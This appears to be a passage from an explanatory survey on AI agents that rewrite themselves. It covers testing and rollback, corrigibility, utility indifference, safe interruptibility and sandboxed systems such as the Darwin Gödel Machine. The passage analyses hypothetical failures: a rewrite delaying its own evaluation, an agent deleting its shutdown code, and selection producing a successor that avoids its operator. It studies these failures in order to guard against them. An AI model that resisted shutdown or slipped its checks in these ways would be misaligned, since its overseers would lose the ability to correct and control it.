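When q is between 0.95% and 9.1%, the rewrite is worth making, but it is better to test it first. At 5%, rewriting at once is worth 104.5 and testing first is worth 108.6. An agent that only checked whether the rewrite beat its present program would go ahead and lose about 4 units. Above 9.1%, the test lets the agent consider rewrites it would otherwise have to reject. Even at 50%, testing first is worth 104.5, compared with 55 for rewriting at once. A slower test is worth less. If the test took 100 steps, the agent should skip it whenever q was below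 6%.

If no test is informative, waiting has no value. After waiting ten steps, the agent still believes q is 5% and has lost ten steps of the expected gain, so the same rewrite is worth 104.1 instead of 104.5. The agent should rewrite at once if q is below 9.1% and otherwise not at all. "Heaven or Hell" is an example.

Most real tests miss some defects. The next table assumes a ten-step test that never raises a false alarm.

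| Share of defects missed | Rewrite at once if q is | Test first if q is | Keep the old program if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.95% | above 0.95% | – |
| 50% | below 1.7% | 1.7% to 16.7% | above 16.7% |
| 90% | below 4.9% | 4.9% to 10% | above 10% |
| All | below 9.1% | – | above 9.1% |

The argument also assumes that the agent can safely run the old program while it tests the rewrite, but waiting can itself cause irreversible harm. Suppose that each step of running the old program carries a 1% chance of permanent ruin, and that the rewrite would remove this danger. Ten steps of testing then carry a risk of almost 10%, and the agent should install the rewrite untested unless q is above about 18%.

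If the agent could undo the rewrite, it could also learn about the new program by installing it. Suppose that installing reveals any defect after ten steps, as testing does, and that the old program is restored if there is one. The two options then differ only in which program runs for those ten steps. The new program earns 1.1 × (1 − q) per step on average and the old one earns 1, so the agent should install first when q is below 9.1% and test first when it is above.

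### Undoing rewrites by their results

The success-story algorithm is an early method for undoing rewrites automatically. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, apply it to a learner that has one life and can change its own policy, including the part of the policy that decides how to make changes. The learner keeps a stack, which is a list where the last item added is the first to come off. The procedure is:

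1. Before each rewrite, copy the parts of the policy that are about to change onto the stack.
2. From time to time, stop to evaluate. Compare the average reward per step since the latest tag (a record of the time and the total reward so far) with the average since the tag below it, or since birth if there is none.
3. If the more recent average is higher, let the rewrites stand and add a new tag.
4. If it is not, use the saved copies to restore the policy as it was at the latest tag, remove that tag, and go back to step 2.

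Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times of the surviving tags, oldest first. After each evaluation,

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

Each surviving tag marks the start of a period, lasting until now, with a higher average rate of reward. This holds in any environment because the algorithm enforces it directly.

For example, a learner earns 50 units in its first 100 steps, sets a tag and makes rewrite A. By step 200 it has 120 units, an average of 0.7 per step since the tag and 0.6 over its life, so the algorithm keeps A. The learner sets a second tag and makes rewrite B, but earns only 60 units in the next 100 steps. The average since the second tag is now 0.6, which is below the 0.65 average since the first, so the algorithm undoes B. It then checks A again and keeps it, because 0.65 is above the lifetime average of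 0.6.

If the learner had earned only 20 units after making B, it would have lost A as well, because the average since the first tag would have fallen to 0.45, below the lifetime average of 0.47. The algorithm evaluates a rewrite by everything that follows it, including the effects of later rewrites. Schmidhuber and colleagues intend this, because an early rewrite may be valuable mainly for the later ones it makes possible. But it means that a harmless rewrite can be undone because a bad one followed it, and a useless one can be kept because good luck followed it. The learner has only one experience from which to judge each rewrite, since it cannot repeat the same period.

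For the same reason, the algorithm restores the program but not the world. It saves only the policy on the stack. If B destroyed the source of the rewards, the learner earns nothing more, even after the algorithm restores the old program. At every later evaluation, the recent average reward is below the lifetime average, so the algorithm undoes whatever the learner has just tried. The list of surviving rewrites stays empty, which satisfies the criterion.

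The steps for saving, comparing and restoring are not part of the policy, so every successor remains subject to them. The timing of evaluations is less secure, because Schmidhuber and colleagues let the policy trigger or delay them. They allow this because nobody knows in advance how long a rewrite needs before its benefits appear. A rewrite could therefore postpone the evaluation that would have removed it.

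### Correction from outside

Testing or undoing a rewrite doesn't help if the agent measures the wrong thing. The chess agent that earned its reward by capturing pieces would pass every evaluation based on its own score. Someone else has to correct such an agent, and the agent has to allow the correction.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents by default have reasons to resist being shut down or having their preferences changed. They study a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. Its utility function should meet four requirements:

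- The agent shuts down safely when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It passes the shutdown behavior on to any subsystem it builds and to its own successors.

Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

The best-known proposal is utility indifference. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines guarding against an AI by putting a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. The AI could still misbehave, because it can try to take control of the detonator or the person first. Armstrong proposes removing this motive by making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

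The method gives the agent a normal goal and a shutdown goal, and pressing the button switches it from the first to the second. After the switch, the method also adds an offset to the agent's score. The offset equals the best score the agent could expect under the normal goal minus the best it can expect under the shutdown goal. If normal work is worth 100 and a clean shutdown is worth 5, the offset is 95. The agent then expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by interfering with it.

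Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an explanatory article on the method, adds that the agent should want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself. The offset does not achieve this. The article reports that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found a flaw in this version and traces it to the minus sign in front of the shutdown goal, which makes the offset grow as shutdown gets worse.

Suppose the agent could rewrite itself to delete its shutdown code, saving 1 unit of upkeep and making normal work worth 101. A clean shutdown would then be impossible, so the value of shutdown would fall from 5 to 0 and the offset would rise to 101. With or without a press, the agent expects 101 if it deletes the code and 100 if it keeps it, so it deletes the code. More generally, an indifferent agent may have no incentive to maintain equipment that is useful only for shutting it down, or to ensure it receives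 the right instruction.

This problem remains despite Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues, which shows that a realistic agent's successors keep its goals. The theorem assumes that utility does not depend on rewrites, but here a rewrite changes the offset. When the agent deletes the code, it is still faithfully pursuing its goal.

### What the theorem on interruption proves

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) ask the narrower question of whether an agent that learns from experience will learn to avoid or seek interruption. In their model, the operator interrupts the agent by temporarily overriding its actions rather than switching it off, and the agent continues afterward.

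*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates an earlier definition of safe interruptibility. A request to interrupt takes effect with a probability that rises towards 1 over time, but the operator must not interrupt so much that the agent can no longer learn. The agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns under these conditions is asymptotically optimal for a world without further interruptions.

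Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Suppose a robot earns 8 units for each parcel it delivers through the left corridor and 10 for each it delivers through the right. When it goes right, the operator takes over half the time and turns it back, and the robot earns nothing on that trip.

- Sarsa, a standard learning method, values a state by the actions that actually follow. It values the right corridor at the average of 10 and 0, which is 5, and learns to go left.
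- Q-learning values a state by the best action available there. It has learned from uninterrupted trips that carrying on is worth 10, so it continues to go right.

The Q-learning robot is safely interruptible because it behaves as though the operator will not step in again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property if it explores enough, and that Sarsa can acquire it with a simple change. They also prove that even ideal, uncomputable agents can be made safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments.

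*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes small test environments for learning agents, attributes the difference to off-policy learning. An off-policy method such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, so it does not matter who chose the actions. The dividing line is inexact, since at least one generalization of Sarsa, an on-policy method, ends up behaving like Q-learning.

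The theorem is an important result about learning, but it covers much less than corrigibility. A safely interruptible agent does not learn to disable the button, but it also does not learn to repair a broken one. The theorem's standard is asymptotic optimality, which a ruined agent can satisfy. The theorem also does not protect against irreversible damage the agent does before the operator reacts.

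The property may also fail to pass to a successor, because it comes from the learning rule, which a rewrite can replace. While the interruptions continue, the Q-learning robot earns an average of 5 per trip and the Sarsa robot earns 8. A gate that compared their rewards would replace Q-learning with Sarsa, and the successor would have learned to avoid the operator. To preserve the property, a designer would have to make the gate check for it separately or put the learning rule where the agent cannot change it.

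### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Systems that rewrite themselves today rely on tests, saved versions and isolation. The best-known example is *Darwin Gödel Machine* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who consider the original Gödel machine's proofs impossible in practice and use scores on programming problems instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model whose weights never change. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats this cycle:

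1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers are more likely to be picked, as are agents with few offspring, and every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it doesn't run or can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
4. Otherwise it joins the archive and attempts 50 more tasks. In the main experiment, an agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two went on to a total of 200.

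The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software. After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. The best agent had better editing tools, made several attempts at each problem and used a model to choose among the attempts.

A second experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark of tasks in several programming languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent did about equally well on both sets, but the best one scored about 7 points lower on the full set. One would expect this drop from choosing the best of many candidates on a small test, and the statistical gates of Wu and colleagues are meant to control this kind of error.

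Most of the improvement was still real. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the original score. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%. On 200 tasks that would be a difference of nine, which could be chance.

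Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, so that it always modified its latest working version. It did worse, because after a poor rewrite it had only the damaged program to build on. With the archive, the system could tolerate temporary drops in score. Two ancestors of the best agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A rule requiring improvement at every step would have rejected both.

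The archive preserves option value. Every earlier version remains available, so a bad rewrite does little harm and the system hardly filters rewrites at all. The safety of this approach depends on isolating the agents. Zhang and colleagues ran them in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, and did not use them for real development work. They also kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents out of the agents' reach. They found no sign of harmful behavior, but warn that a benchmark that leaves out safety could make misalignment worse from one generation to the next. A rewrite can also score well without doing the intended task.

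### Later systems

Several later designs change how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent and all its descendants. Like the success-story algorithm, it gives a rewrite credit for what later rewrites achieve. According to its subtitle, *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) pursues open-ended improvement through shared experience. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem, so it has less opportunity to test a change before relying on it.

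Other designs let the agent rewrite more of itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This removes a limit on what the system can discover, but restoring only the agent's task code from a saved copy would not repair a mistake in that procedure.

Wei and colleagues report that HarnessOpt, a method that revises the software around a fixed model, raised the score of a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, from 29.9% to 77.6% on a set of spreadsheet tasks. The larger GPT-5.5 scored 76.2% with an older method, although the comparison does not control for cost. Wei and colleagues also point out that two other systems, HarnessBank and Self-Harness, reuse the same tasks to screen successive rewrites, so those systems' checks lack the statistical guarantee that fresh tasks would provide.

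Most of this work still depends on people to catch problems that the tests miss. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. Nearly all concern systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Few systems approve their own changes without review, and even fewer also rewrite the standard they use to judge those changes. The survey covers only published work, so it may miss the most advanced systems inside companies.

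### What a rollback can reach

An operator who restores an old version needs to know which of the new version's effects this will undo. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) studies this for software that adds and removes components while it runs, including agents that rewrite their own components. Each change a component makes inside the system comes with an inverse, and the system applies these inverses in reverse order when it removes the component.

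This works only inside what they call the system boundary. Something lies inside the boundary if only the system can modify it and the system can restore its earlier state. A private scratch file is inside, but a file that other programs read or write is outside, even if both are on the same disk. A single operation can cross the boundary partway through. When a component opens a network connection, the system can close the connection, but it cannot take back data that the component has already sent.

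Shi and colleagues describe two ways to deal with effects outside the boundary. The system can withhold an output until it is certain that it will not roll back the state that produced it. This is another form of waiting, and it works only if the output is still useful when it arrives. The system can also compensate for an effect, for example by refunding a charge. Compensation restores something the application accepts as equivalent, not the original state, and the paper's proofs do not automatically apply to it. For instance, someone would have to prove again that undoing one component leaves the work of the others intact.

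The recovery process must also keep working after the rewrite, and Shi and colleagues warn that a faulty self-modification can disable it. Their software, Cordis, keeps a backup while it replaces modules and restores the old ones if a new one fails to load. This does not protect against a program that starts normally and then does harm.

Restoring all the code may still leave parts of a bad rewrite in place. Wei and colleagues note that an agent may have saved skills, memories and cached results derived from the rewrite, and other teams may have copied a faulty procedure into their own systems. The operator has to find these too.

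Wei and colleagues conclude that rollback "covers only effects within its recovery model". Restoring a robot's software changes its future commands but does not reverse wear or an injury. Restoring a hospital's software does not bring back a missed chance to treat a patient. They therefore recommend authorization checks and physical or spending limits on consequential actions. For robots, they would put emergency stops and limits on force and speed outside the part of the system the agent can edit.
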